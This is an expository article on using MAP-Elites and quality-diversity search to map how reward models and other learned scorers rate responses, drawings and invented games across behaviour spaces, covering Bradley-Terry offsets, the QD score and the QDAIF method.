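# Reading a learned reward model by mapping its scores across a behaviour space

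## Reward models, behaviour spaces and MAP-Elites

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which predicts how much people would prefer that response. Companies that build chatbots train a language model to produce responses that score highly, and they use the same scores to choose among candidate responses and to filter training data. The reward model learns its standard from many human choices and stores it in its weights. Nobody writes the standard down, so developers have to work out what it is after training.

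A score map is one way to find out which kinds of response a reward model scores highly, and how highly. The researcher picks a few measurable properties of a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds. These properties are the axes of a behaviour space, a term from robotics, where the axes described how a robot moved. The researcher divides each axis into ranges, which splits the space into cells, then fills the cells with responses and looks at their scores.

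Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of why such a map might be useful. The prompt is a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. One response is long, with bold text and several paragraphs, and attributes the colours to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. The other is short and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false response slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one. A single pair can't show whether length and bold text raise the score in general, or by how much. That requires many responses that vary in length and use of bold text. The quantities that Shinoda and colleagues measured (characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt) could all serve as axes.

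### From choices to numbers

A reward model is trained on choices in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The model is usually a language model with a new last layer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the common design, in which the network takes the prompt and a response as input, and a linear layer turns the network's internal representation at the final token into one number.

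No annotator ever supplies that number, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any number, positive or negative. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the formula becomes

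$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the labelled pairs, which makes the recorded choices more probable. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

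The reward model scored the false response only 0.0156 higher than the other, which corresponds to a 50.4% chance that a judge would choose the false one. Both scores were around −3, but that value means nothing by itself.

### The constant that training leaves free

Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new score $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

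$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The constant cancels, so the predicted preferences and the training loss are unchanged, and no amount of data of this kind can favour $r$ over $r'$. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero point on the reward scale.

Suppose one response scores 4 on a prompt whose typical response scores 3, and another scores 2 on a prompt whose typical response scores −1. The first has the higher score but is only 1 point above typical for its prompt, which gives it a predicted 73% chance of beating a typical response. The second is 3 points above typical, which gives it a 95% chance. Subtracting 3 from every score on the first prompt and adding 1 to every score on the second changes the two scores to 1 and 3. This reverses their order but doesn't change the model's prediction for any choice an annotator could face.

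Each prompt's constant can distort a map that pools responses to many prompts. If the map keeps the best score in each cell, responses to a prompt with a large constant can take every cell they reach, whatever their quality. Averaging the scores in each cell can also mislead. If most of the long responses answer programming prompts, and those prompts have high constants, the cells for long responses will have high averages even if length has no effect on the score.

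Raw scores seem to be at least partly comparable across prompts, and subtracting each prompt's typical score can make selection worse. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) took 378 prompts with four responses each, all rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used six reward models to select the top 30% of the whole pool. Selection by raw score gave sets with a mean rating between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for random selection. The study then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which two language models had written for the purpose. This lowered the mean rating of the selected sets for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

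So the offsets carried some information about which prompts had good responses available. Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise choices, where the loss does not constrain the offset, and these lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points, on the whole no less than the models fitted to ratings. Presumably the offsets carry this information because one network scores all prompts and cannot set each prompt's level independently, though the experiment was not designed to show that. But some of the offset looks like noise. In a second set of prompts, the human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six models' scores.

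In principle the constant can take any value, but in practice it is partly informative, and a map alone can't separate the arbitrary part from the informative part. It is safest to draw a separate map for each prompt. Failing that, one can report each score as a gain over a stated set of reference responses, preferably beside the raw score. The choice of reference set also affects the results, which shifted by nearly a tenth of a point for some reward models when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used references from only one of their two language models.

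The problem comes from within-prompt comparisons, and other training methods avoid it. A model fitted directly to ratings is penalised for putting a prompt's scores at the wrong level. Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory forbids this. The two prompts' constants would then no longer cancel, and the data would contain information about their difference. Anyone reading a map therefore needs to know how the reward model was trained.

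### MAP-Elites on a small grid

If the cells are filled only by sampling responses, some will get few or none, and the best response of a rare kind may never turn up. MAP-Elites (short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites") is a search algorithm for this situation. It keeps the highest-scoring item found so far in each cell, called the elite, and makes new items by altering existing elites. The set of elites is called the archive. MAP-Elites is the standard example of quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for many good items of different kinds instead of a single best one.

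This toy example, with invented scores, shows the whole procedure. The prompt is "Is it safe to reheat rice?" The search tries to raise a quantity called the fitness function, which here is a reward model's score. The researcher chooses two axes, length and confidence. She divides length at 60 and 150 words into short, medium and long responses. She measures confidence with a classifier that returns a number from 0 to 1, and divides that range into thirds, which she labels hedged, plain and emphatic. Combining the three length categories with the three confidence categories gives nine cells.

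She seeds the archive with four responses from a language model. One is short and hedged and scores 0.4. Two are medium-length and plain, with scores of 1.1 and 0.7. They fall in the same cell, which can hold only one elite, so she keeps the one that scored 1.1. The fourth is long and plain, scores 1.6, and fills a third cell.

From here on the algorithm repeats one loop. It picks a filled cell at random, takes the elite from it, and makes a varied copy (with text, one can ask a language model for a rewrite). It scores the copy and measures its length and confidence. If the cell where the copy belongs is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell already has an elite, the copy replaces it only when its score is higher. Seven rounds might go like this:

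| Round | Elite picked | Where the copy lands | Score | Result | Filled cells | Sum of elite scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | – | – | – | three elites stored | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | medium, plain | medium, emphatic | 1.9 | stored | 4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | medium, emphatic | long, emphatic | 2.3 | stored | 5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | long, emphatic | medium, emphatic | 2.1 | replaces 1.9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | short, hedged | short, hedged | 0.2 | discarded | 5 | 7.5 |
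| 5 | long, plain | long, hedged | 0.9 | stored | 6 | 8.4 |
| 6 | short, hedged | short, plain | 0.5 | stored | 7 | 8.9 |
| 7 | medium, plain | short, emphatic | −0.3 | stored | 8 | 8.6 |

Round 3 is the interesting one. A medium response became a long one in round 2, and cutting the long one down again gave a better medium response than the original. The search for one cell helped the search for another. The archive at the end looks like this:

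| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.4 | empty | 0.9 |
| Plain | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Emphatic | −0.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

On a naive reading, this reward model scores long responses above short ones at every level of confidence and rewards emphasis unless the response is short.

Two numbers usually describe how well such a search has gone. Coverage is the fraction of cells that meet a stated condition. Here the condition is holding at least one response, which 8 of the 9 cells do (89%). The QD score is the sum of the elites' scores over all the filled cells, here 8.6. It is useful because it rises both when a search fills new cells and when it improves old ones. Pugh, Soros and Stanley introduced it in 2015 and used it in *Quality Diversity* (2016) to compare algorithms on robot mazes.

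With reward models, the QD score does not always rise as the search proceeds. In round 7 the search found a new kind of response, but the QD score fell from 8.9 to 8.6 because the new elite had a negative score. Adding 1 to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but the QD score then rises from 15.9 to 16.6 in the same round. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $c$ times the number of filled cells to the QD score, so a large enough constant makes it little more than a measure of coverage. Researchers can still use it to compare two searches on one prompt with one scorer, provided that the offset is the same and is stated, but it is useless for comparisons across reward models.

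Both measures also depend on how the researcher divides the axes. If she divides length into six ranges instead of three, the same eight responses cover 44% of the resulting 18 cells. For this reason, Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed alternatives to the QD score that don't use cells.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give two possible causes of an empty cell. Either nothing that belongs in the cell exists, or the search failed to find it. In the toy case, a hedged response of medium length clearly can exist, so the search failed and the gap is not evidence about the reward model. Mouret and Clune define coverage over the cells that can be filled, but in a behaviour space for text, often no one knows which cells those are.

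### What the method was for

Mouret and Clune developed MAP-Elites to "illuminate" a search space, not to study reward models. An ordinary optimiser returns the fastest robot, which tells an engineer little about how speed depends on the robot's other properties. MAP-Elites returns the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one and so on, so the engineer can see how height and weight affect the highest speed found.

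In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, a map exposed a flaw in the scorer, which is roughly what one hopes for when the scorer is a reward model. They evolved soft robots in a simulator, scored them by the distance covered in ten seconds, and mapped them by how much of the available space the body filled and how much of it was stiff "bone". Robots with more bone were generally slower. But the maps also had a thin strip of fast robots where the body filled about 7% of the space. These were vertical sheets one unit thick, which did well because of some quirk of the simulator. Mouret and Clune thought it might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs of an ordinary optimiser to find the strip, which was easy to see on the map.

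In the same experiment, the researchers compared the elite in each cell a run had filled with the best solution any run had found there. MAP-Elites did significantly worse on this measure than ordinary evolutionary algorithms, most likely because it spreads its budget over a very large number of cells. An elite's score is therefore a lower bound on the best score possible in its cell, and can be well below it. A small difference between neighbouring cells may only mean that the search was luckier in one of them. The researchers also called all their data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

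*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), where MAP-Elites first appeared, gives a firmer comparison with random sampling. It used a simulated six-legged robot whose gait depended on 36 parameters, and scored each gait by walking speed. The behaviour space had six axes, one per leg, each recording the share of time that leg touched the ground. With five values per axis, this makes 15,625 cells. After one million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled 10,670 cells (68%) and random sampling had filled 5,928 (38%), both medians over eight runs. After twenty million evaluations, random sampling had filled 8,624 cells, still fewer than MAP-Elites had after one million.

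The difference in quality was larger still. At twenty million evaluations, the average elite walked at 0.22 metres per second under MAP-Elites and at 0.06 under random sampling. This is good evidence that altering elites beats random sampling when most random settings produce a robot that can hardly walk. It is less clear how far this carries over to text, where the obvious alternative is to sample from a language model, a much stronger baseline than random motor settings. Nearly everything a language model writes is already a passable response, and a model asked for a long, hedged answer will usually produce one.

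### Best scores, mean scores and complete rankings

MAP-Elites produces an elite map, which records the best score found in each cell. To make one, a researcher needs the reward model, a way to measure where responses fall on the axes, a way to vary responses, and enough computing time to search. The map gives evidence of how high the score can go for a given kind of response. This is what matters to someone worried about optimisation, because training a chatbot also pushes it towards high-scoring responses. The map is a poor guide to how the reward model scores responses of that kind in general, because the maximum can come from a single unusual response.

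An average map shows the mean score of a sample of responses in each cell. It needs no search, but the source of the sample must be specified. One natural choice is the output of a particular language model. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. On that view, a cell's mean is the expected score of the model's responses that fall in the cell. A different language model will give different means, even with the same reward model. Cells that the language model rarely reaches will have unreliable means, or none.

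The elite map and the average map can rank the same cells in opposite orders. Suppose that twenty long, emphatic responses include one with a score of 2.3 and nineteen with 0.5, while twenty medium-length, emphatic ones have a best score of 2.1 and a mean of 1.8. The long cell ranks higher on the elite map but far lower on the average map, where its score is 0.59. Both maps are correct, so an author who writes that a reward model "prefers" long, emphatic responses should say which map the claim is based on.

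If the set of possible responses is small enough, a researcher can score and rank all of them instead of searching or sampling. This ranking needs no axes, and it identifies the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses with certainty. If the researcher adds axes afterwards, they can calculate the exact maximum and mean of every cell from the same scores. Mouret and Clune considered MAP-Elites unnecessary wherever one can step through the behaviour space directly, and enumeration does just as well for some small sets of edited texts. But the number of possible responses grows very quickly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 answers of one token and 2.5 billion answers of two.

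## Drawings and games scored by models of small human samples

Researchers have also used MAP-Elites on things other than text. In two cases the fitness function came from a small amount of human material: one artist's opinions of 257 drawings, and 98 games that people invented for an experiment. The first scorer is a formula that depends only on a drawing's brightness, and the second was trained to tell human games from damaged copies. Neither is a reward model, but both are simple enough to read directly, so one can compare what a map seems to show with what the scorer computes.

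### A brightness score for one artist's taste

The drawing program releases moving "agents" onto a blank canvas, and each one draws a line until its lifetime runs out. Seventeen parameters control the result, including the agents' speed and density, the kind of noise that steers them, and how far they follow straight, circular or spiral paths. The same values always produce the same drawing.

To find out what the artist liked, the researchers generated 257 drawings from random parameters and had the artist judge them twice. First, the artist compared the drawings in pairs, picking the more likeable one or calling a draw. Each drawing came up about eight times in over 1,000 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the drawings using Glicko, a rating system for competitive games. Next, the artist gave each drawing a score from 0 to 5. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.74, where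 1 would mean identical order. Some mismatch is unsurprising because many of the drawings looked alike and the artist was probably tired. The correlation is a rough guide to how well any scorer could predict this artist.

The researchers then computed image measures such as entropy, fractal dimension and several kinds of complexity, and checked which ones correlated with the artist's judgements. Mean brightness and the skewness of the brightness histogram had the strongest correlations, both 0.54. They chose mean brightness, which is quick to compute. If the relation is linear, mean brightness leaves about 70% of the variation in the artist's judgements unexplained.

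A score that rises with brightness has an obvious winner, which is a blank white page. The researchers therefore wanted a "hat" shape, with a peak at a brightness of 0.75 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a score of zero for pages that are almost entirely black or white. Their published formula, for a drawing with mean brightness $\mu$, is

$$F = \begin{cases} (\gamma-\mu_{\min})\,\mu+\mu_{\min} & \mu_{\min}\le\mu<\gamma\\ (\mu_{\max}-\gamma)\,\mu-\gamma & \gamma\le\mu\le\mu_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

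with $\mu_{\min}=0.05$, $\gamma=0.75$ and $\mu_{\max}=0.95$. This isn't a hat. The score climbs from 0.085 to 0.575 as brightness approaches 0.75, then drops to −0.6 and stays negative up to 0.95. A slightly pale drawing would score worse than a blank page. Most likely the formula has a misprint and the program did what the researchers describe, but anyone rebuilding the map would have to settle that first.

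The map's axes don't correspond to named properties such as "length", so one has to look at the drawings in a region to learn what it contains. The researchers passed each drawing through ResNet-152, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and took 2,048 numbers from one of its late layers. They reduced these to two with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items close together, which they had fitted to 738 random drawings. They then divided the resulting plane into an 8×8 grid of 64 cells. Drawings in neighbouring cells should look alike, at least by the network's measure.

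The search ran for 100 generations of 25 drawings each, or 2,500 in all. It picked cells at random, filled or empty, and made new random drawings whenever it picked an empty one. The share of filled cells peaked at generation 60. Mean fitness rose more slowly and dipped slightly whenever many new cells filled at once.

The researchers ran the search several times and got varied drawings with high fitness each time. Some had forms the researchers had never seen in several months of adjusting the parameters by hand. This is reasonable evidence that the search can help an artist find unfamiliar forms. The researchers reported no ratings of the elites by the artist, so the result doesn't show that they are good drawings. They also reported no comparison with 2,500 random drawings, which might have included unfamiliar forms too.

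The map is even less informative about the artist's taste, because every score on it depends on brightness alone. A cell's score shows only how close drawings of that kind came to the target brightness. A map of the artist's own ratings, averaged within each of the 64 cells, would have been better. It would be noisy, with only about four drawings per cell, but it would show what the artist liked. When the researchers plotted the 257 rated drawings by visual similarity, many of the highly rated ones fell along one band, with a separate patch outside it.

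### General models as stand-ins for an artist

A better scorer might not need to be fitted to the artist. Krol and McCormack tested this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, using abstract drawings from another program, which imitates a harmonograph (a nineteenth-century device that draws with swinging pendulums). An artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons among 100 designs, some random and some hand-picked, and the Glicko system turned these into a ranking. Krol and McCormack then measured how well various scorers reproduced the ranking.

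One of these was CLIP-IQA, which uses a model trained to match images with their captions. It measures how close an image is to each of two opposite phrases, "Good design" and "Bad design", and combines the two results into one score between 0 and 1. Another was a judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which compared two designs at a time, described them, gave a reason and picked a winner. Glicko again turned the wins into a ranking. The last column of the table gives approximate counts calculated from the published overlap figures.

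| Scorer | Rank correlation with the artist | Designs shared with the artist's top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.06 | 1 |
| Structural complexity | 0.36 | 2 |
| Best older complexity measure | 0.43 | 2 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 9 |
| Judge model, no reasons asked for | 0.64 | 1 |
| Judge model, reasons first | 0.80 | 9 |

The two best correlations are much higher than the 0.54 for brightness, although the designs were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 100 designs included messy ones with little structure. Ranking those lowest is easy and can produce a good correlation, which may explain some of the success.

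Agreement on the top designs was much worse. Neither CLIP-IQA nor the judge model had any of the artist's five favourites in its top five. Their top tens each shared about one design with the artist's, which is what random picking would give. The overlap in the top twenty was nine designs, a real but modest improvement on the four expected from random picking.

This matters for an elite map because a model's scores can match a person's taste well across a whole sample and still rank the wrong items highest. The artist's own inconsistency may explain part of the mismatch, since one person's top five is probably not very stable either.

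Krol and McCormack also give a reason to prefer comparisons to single scores. They cite Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, who argue that emotions are ordinal, meaning roughly that people judge how they feel about one thing relative to another and not on a fixed inner scale. If so, scoring something from 0 to 5 requires a judgement that people don't naturally make. The results give this argument little support, because the judge model's comparisons reached a correlation of 0.80 and CLIP-IQA's single scores reached 0.79. Krol and McCormack suggest that a larger judge model or a different ranking method might show a clearer advantage. Comparing all 4,950 pairs took about 16 minutes, while CLIP-IQA took less than a second. Sampling a tenth of the pairs lowered the correlation only to 0.75.

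Comparisons also had practical advantages. CLIP-IQA gave one poor design 0.86 and a good one 0.84, and the artist could do little to correct it. With comparisons, each design meets many others, so one bad verdict matters less. The artist also preferred the judge model because its prompts had a visible effect. For example, a prompt that favoured butterflies produced butterfly-like drawings. But after several generations the judge model often led the search to designs that were too dark and dense, even when the prompt included a warning against them.

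MAP-Elites could use ordinal judgements, since it only checks whether a new item beats the current elite. Comparing cells with one another requires a common scale, which Glicko or a Bradley-Terry model can derive from the judgements. Krol and McCormack used an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, so they did not try this.

### Ninety-eight games and 100,352 corrupted ones

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, built a much richer scorer. They put online participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and asked each one to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After exclusions they had 98 games. They translated each by hand into a short program with gameplay rules, a scoring rule and, optionally, a setup and a condition that ends the game. (They call the gameplay rules "preferences", a term from automated planning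 that has nothing to do with what people prefer.)

The fitness function is a weighted sum,

$$f(g)=\theta\cdot\varphi(g)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\varphi_i(g),$$

where each $\varphi_i(g)$ is a named property of the game $g$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\theta_i$ is its learned weight. There are 89 of these features. Some measure the size and depth of the program. Others detect nonsense, such as a rule that defines an object and never uses it. Five measure how typical the program's symbols are of the human games, according to a simple language model fitted to those games. Two more check whether any player in 382 recorded play sessions ever brought about the situations that the game describes. A game that requires a ball on the desk does better on these than one that requires a bed on the desk.

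To learn the weights, Davidson and colleagues needed bad games to contrast with the good ones. They took each human game, deleted a random part of its program and regrew that part at random from the grammar. The results usually obey the grammar but make little sense. With 1,024 corruptions per game, this gave 100,352 negative examples. For a human game $g^+$ and corrupted games $g^-_1,\dots,g^-_K$, training lowers

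$$-\log\frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f(g^-_k)}}.$$

With $K=1$ this becomes $-\log\sigma\big(f(g^+)-f(g^-)\big)$, the same loss that trains a reward model. The data differ because a program produced the losing games by corrupting human ones, and no person compared the games. A high score therefore means that a game looks more like one a participant invented than like a corrupted version of it. Training never compares two human games, so any ranking of them is a by-product of learning to distinguish human games from corrupted ones.

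The offset problem is milder here than with reward models. All the games belong to the same room, and Davidson and colleagues shuffled the corrupted games so that each human game was compared with corrupted versions of many others. This leaves one free constant for the whole map instead of one per prompt.

A sample of 98 games is small for fitting this many weights. Davidson and colleagues also chose the features partly by hand. They looked at the corrupted games that scored highest, added features to penalise their flaws, and removed features that received little weight. They then fitted the final function to all 98 games. As a check, they fitted another version to 78 games and ran the search again. The results were similar, including in the cells of the 20 games they had left out, but they still list possible overfitting as a limitation. They also note that a single function can't represent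 the tastes of different participants.

### Two thousand kinds of game

The behaviour space has eleven axes. Nine of them each count how many of a game's rules resemble one example rule that Davidson and colleagues picked from the participants' games. The examples include throwing a ball into a bin from the rug, leaving an object in a closed drawer, and copying a building made of blocks. The other two axes record whether the game has a setup and how many rules it has, up to four.

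These combine into 2,000 cells, spread unevenly across the number of rules. A game with one rule can match one of the nine examples or none, with or without a setup, which makes 20 cells. Two rules give 110 cells, three give 440 and four give 1,430. Games with four rules therefore take up over 70% of the map, so any figure for the whole archive mostly reflects them. The 98 human games fall in only 47 cells, and the other 1,953 have none.

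Davidson and colleagues first measured the resemblance between rules by edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one program into another. The search soon filled different cells with nearly the same game by finding rules that were written very differently but meant nearly the same thing. A search can exploit flaws in an axis as well as flaws in the scorer. The final version compares which kinds of action and object each rule mentions. If a rule matches several examples equally well, the program picks one at random, so a game's cell depends partly on chance.

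Another axis is a yes-or-no coherence check. It combines 21 of the features, each of which should be present in all plausible human games or in none. For example, every rule must contribute to the scoring or to ending the game. All 98 human games pass. The axis doubles the archive to 4,000 cells, but Davidson and colleagues report only the games that pass. The games that fail are kept as possible parents for new games, since a broken game with a high score may need only a small change to become sound.

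Davidson and colleagues sampled 1,024 random programs from the grammar and used the fittest to fill up to 128 cells of the initial archive. They included no human games, which affected the outcome only through the scorer and the choice of axes. The search then made about 6.1 million attempts. It filled 95% of the 2,000 reported cells within the first tenth of those attempts and eventually filled them all. Sampling the same number of programs from the grammar without a search filled few cells and gave low scores. In the finished archive, 1,889 of the 2,000 games scored above the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly 1,000 scored above the median human game.

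### What people thought of the games

Those figures come from the scorer, so Davidson and colleagues asked 100 new participants to rate 30 human games, the 30 elites from the same cells ("matched") and 30 elites from cells with no human example ("unmatched"). Each participant saw three of each kind without knowing which was which. GPT-4 turned all the programs, including the human ones, into plain English so that writing style would not reveal the source. The mean ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were as follows.

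| | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The raters did not reliably distinguish matched games from human ones on any of the seven questions. The matched games weren't simply copies of the human ones. Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded play sessions satisfied part of each game, and only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of the relevant sessions. Raters found unmatched games significantly less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than both other groups.

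The result for unmatched games is probably too favourable. Davidson and colleagues sampled 40 unmatched games but dropped the ten with the lowest fitness because they scored far below the other groups. The remaining 30 are also a tiny sample of the 1,953 cells. The raters agreed little with each other, reaching 0.15 for human-likeness and at most 0.23 on any question, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, human and matched games may really differ even though the study found no significant difference. The regression estimated a gap of 0.20 in human-likeness between them, but given the standard error, the gap could be about 0.7, half as large as the gap between human and unmatched games.

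Raters found games with higher fitness scores more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative, less difficult and less helpful. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the unmatched games alone, where one might expect the scorer to fail. Fitness still predicted how understandable, fun to play and human-like raters found the games.

But with fitness held constant, raters judged matched games more human-like than unmatched ones, by 0.84 on the regression's scale ($P=0.005$). So the scorer could put unmatched games in a sensible order and still rate them too highly compared with matched ones. A reader who compared a matched cell with an unmatched one by score alone would have overrated the unmatched cell, which had no human example.

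There may be a similar effect within the matched cells. Holding fitness constant widened the gap in human-likeness between human and matched games from 0.20 to 0.61, just short of significance ($P=0.056$). This widening implies that the matched games had higher fitness on average than the human games they were paired with. The search had raised their scores without making the raters like them more.

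### Comparing the map with the weights

With a neural reward model, a pattern on the map is often the only clue to what the scorer rewards. With a weighted sum of named features, one can look up the answer. The difference between any two games splits exactly into one term per feature:

$$f(g)-f(g')=\sum_i\theta_i\big(\varphi_i(g)-\varphi_i(g')\big).$$

If one cell's elite scores half a point higher than its neighbour's, comparing their weighted features shows which ones account for the difference. Since every feature lies between 0 and 1, no game can score more than the sum of the positive weights. The true maximum is probably lower because some features exclude each other.

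The highest-scoring games, both human and generated, are mostly simple ball-throwing games. They score well because many participants invented throwing games, which makes the symbols that describe throwing typical of the human games. The two largest weights belong to features that measure how typical a program's symbols are of those games, first for the whole program and then for its gameplay rules. The third largest belongs to the check against recorded play. None of the features that Davidson and colleagues list is specifically about balls or throwing. Anyone who reused the method expecting it to reward throwing would be misled, because participants in a room full of puzzles would presumably have produced a scorer that favoured puzzles.

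The weights also explain the creativity result, because a scorer whose largest weights reward resemblance to existing games tends to rank the most ordinary games highest. Davidson and colleagues call this mode seeking and add a second cause, that a longer program has more places for something to go wrong.

Individual weights can also mislead, because whether a setup raises or lowers a game's score depends on the sum of several terms. Three of the ten largest positive weights are on features that record a missing or minimal setup, which on their own suggest that games without a setup score higher. But another of the ten rewards a setup typical of human games, and a game with no setup can't benefit from that in the same way. Davidson and colleagues included one of the three features precisely to compensate for this. The map shows the total, so one could compare each pair of cells that differ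 only in whether the game has a setup.

A feature list also shows what a scorer can't detect. In one unmatched elite, the player is supposed to throw golf balls into a bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every ball that ends up in the bin. It scored 36.07, while a participant's game about throwing dodgeballs into a bin scored 36.15. The features check that each rule appears in the scoring and that the total can rise above zero, but not that the scoring rewards the player for following the rules.

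Named features also make experiments easy. Davidson and colleagues removed the two features that use the recorded play, refitted the weights and ran the search again. In the original archive, 1,515 of the 2,000 games contained only parts that some player had carried out. Without the two features, the number fell to 584. The comparison is a little circular, because the test used the same recordings as the features, but it shows that these two weights had a large effect on which games filled the map, which could not be seen from the map alone.

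## Short texts scored by a language model

A language model can score a text on qualities that are hard to write down as features, such as whether a story has an interesting plot, but there are no named weights to look up afterwards. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduces QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites built around such a scorer. A generator model writes new texts, and a judge model scores each one and determines its position on every axis.

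In the main experiments, the judge had 70 billion parameters. Bradley and colleagues had fine-tuned it to follow instructions on existing collections of language tasks. They did not train it on human preferences, so it is not a reward model.

### From an answer to a number

For stories, the judge receives a text and an instruction to answer "yes" if the text contains a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and "no" otherwise. The instruction describes a good story as one that flows well, has an interesting plot, and avoids repetition, titles and web addresses.

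The program ignores the answer itself and looks at the probabilities behind it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "yes" and "no". Bradley and colleagues derive the score from the logarithms of these two probabilities and give its range as 0 to 1, which fits the usual normalisation:

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}=\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}\big).$$

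If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The position on an axis comes from the same calculation with a different pair of answers, such as "romance" and "horror".

This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares two answers about one text instead of comparing two texts. It has no free constant, and a score of 0.9 has the same meaning for every text. The disadvantage is that the score flattens near 1. When the difference in log probability rises from 5.3 to 6.9, the score rises only from 0.995 to 0.999.

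A reward model could replace the judge in this loop. Its scores would have no ceiling, but the zero point on each prompt's map would be arbitrary, and the researcher could no longer change the criterion by rewording a question.

In the experiment on opinions about eating vegetables, the "quality" question is only whether the text is about someone's liking for vegetables and their reasons. A clumsy opinion can therefore score 0.99 as easily as a good one. The map shows relevance to the topic, although the paper calls it quality.

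### Three parents and uneven cells

The generator is a 13-billion-parameter model that continues whatever text it receives. In a method called language model crossover, the program prompts it with three existing stories, each introduced as "a random example" of a story about a spy and a politician, and the model continues the pattern with a fourth. The model generates the first 50 texts in a run from three examples that the researchers wrote. After that, the examples are elites from the archive. Opinions can be up to 50 tokens long and stories up to 100.

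Each single-axis map has 20 cells of unequal width. The judge's probabilities don't change evenly as a text becomes more positive or more romantic, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower at the ends. Seven cells divide the range from 0 to 0.05 and another seven divide the range from 0.95 to 1, while two cells cover 0.2 to 0.8.

Compared with 20 equal cells, the uneven cells gave a higher QD score for opinions and a lower one for stories on the horror–romance axis. With equal cells, the elite at the horror end was a fairly mild story about a burglar in a politician's mansion, which scored 0.98. With uneven cells, it was a story about a plan to make a stew from the politician's organs, which scored 0.81. The equal cell is ten times as wide, so a mild story could qualify for it and beat the gruesome ones. Horror appears to score about as well as romance on the map with equal cells,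 but much of the horror side looks weak on the map with uneven cells. Both maps use the same judge and questions.

### A review that only announces itself

Aleph Alpha, whose models ran these experiments, published an earlier version of the method in a blog post, *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*. The task was to write reviews of the action film *Die Hard*. The judge supplied only the positions on the axes, and the score came from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The fitness function was the cosine similarity between the review's list and the list for the reference phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'".

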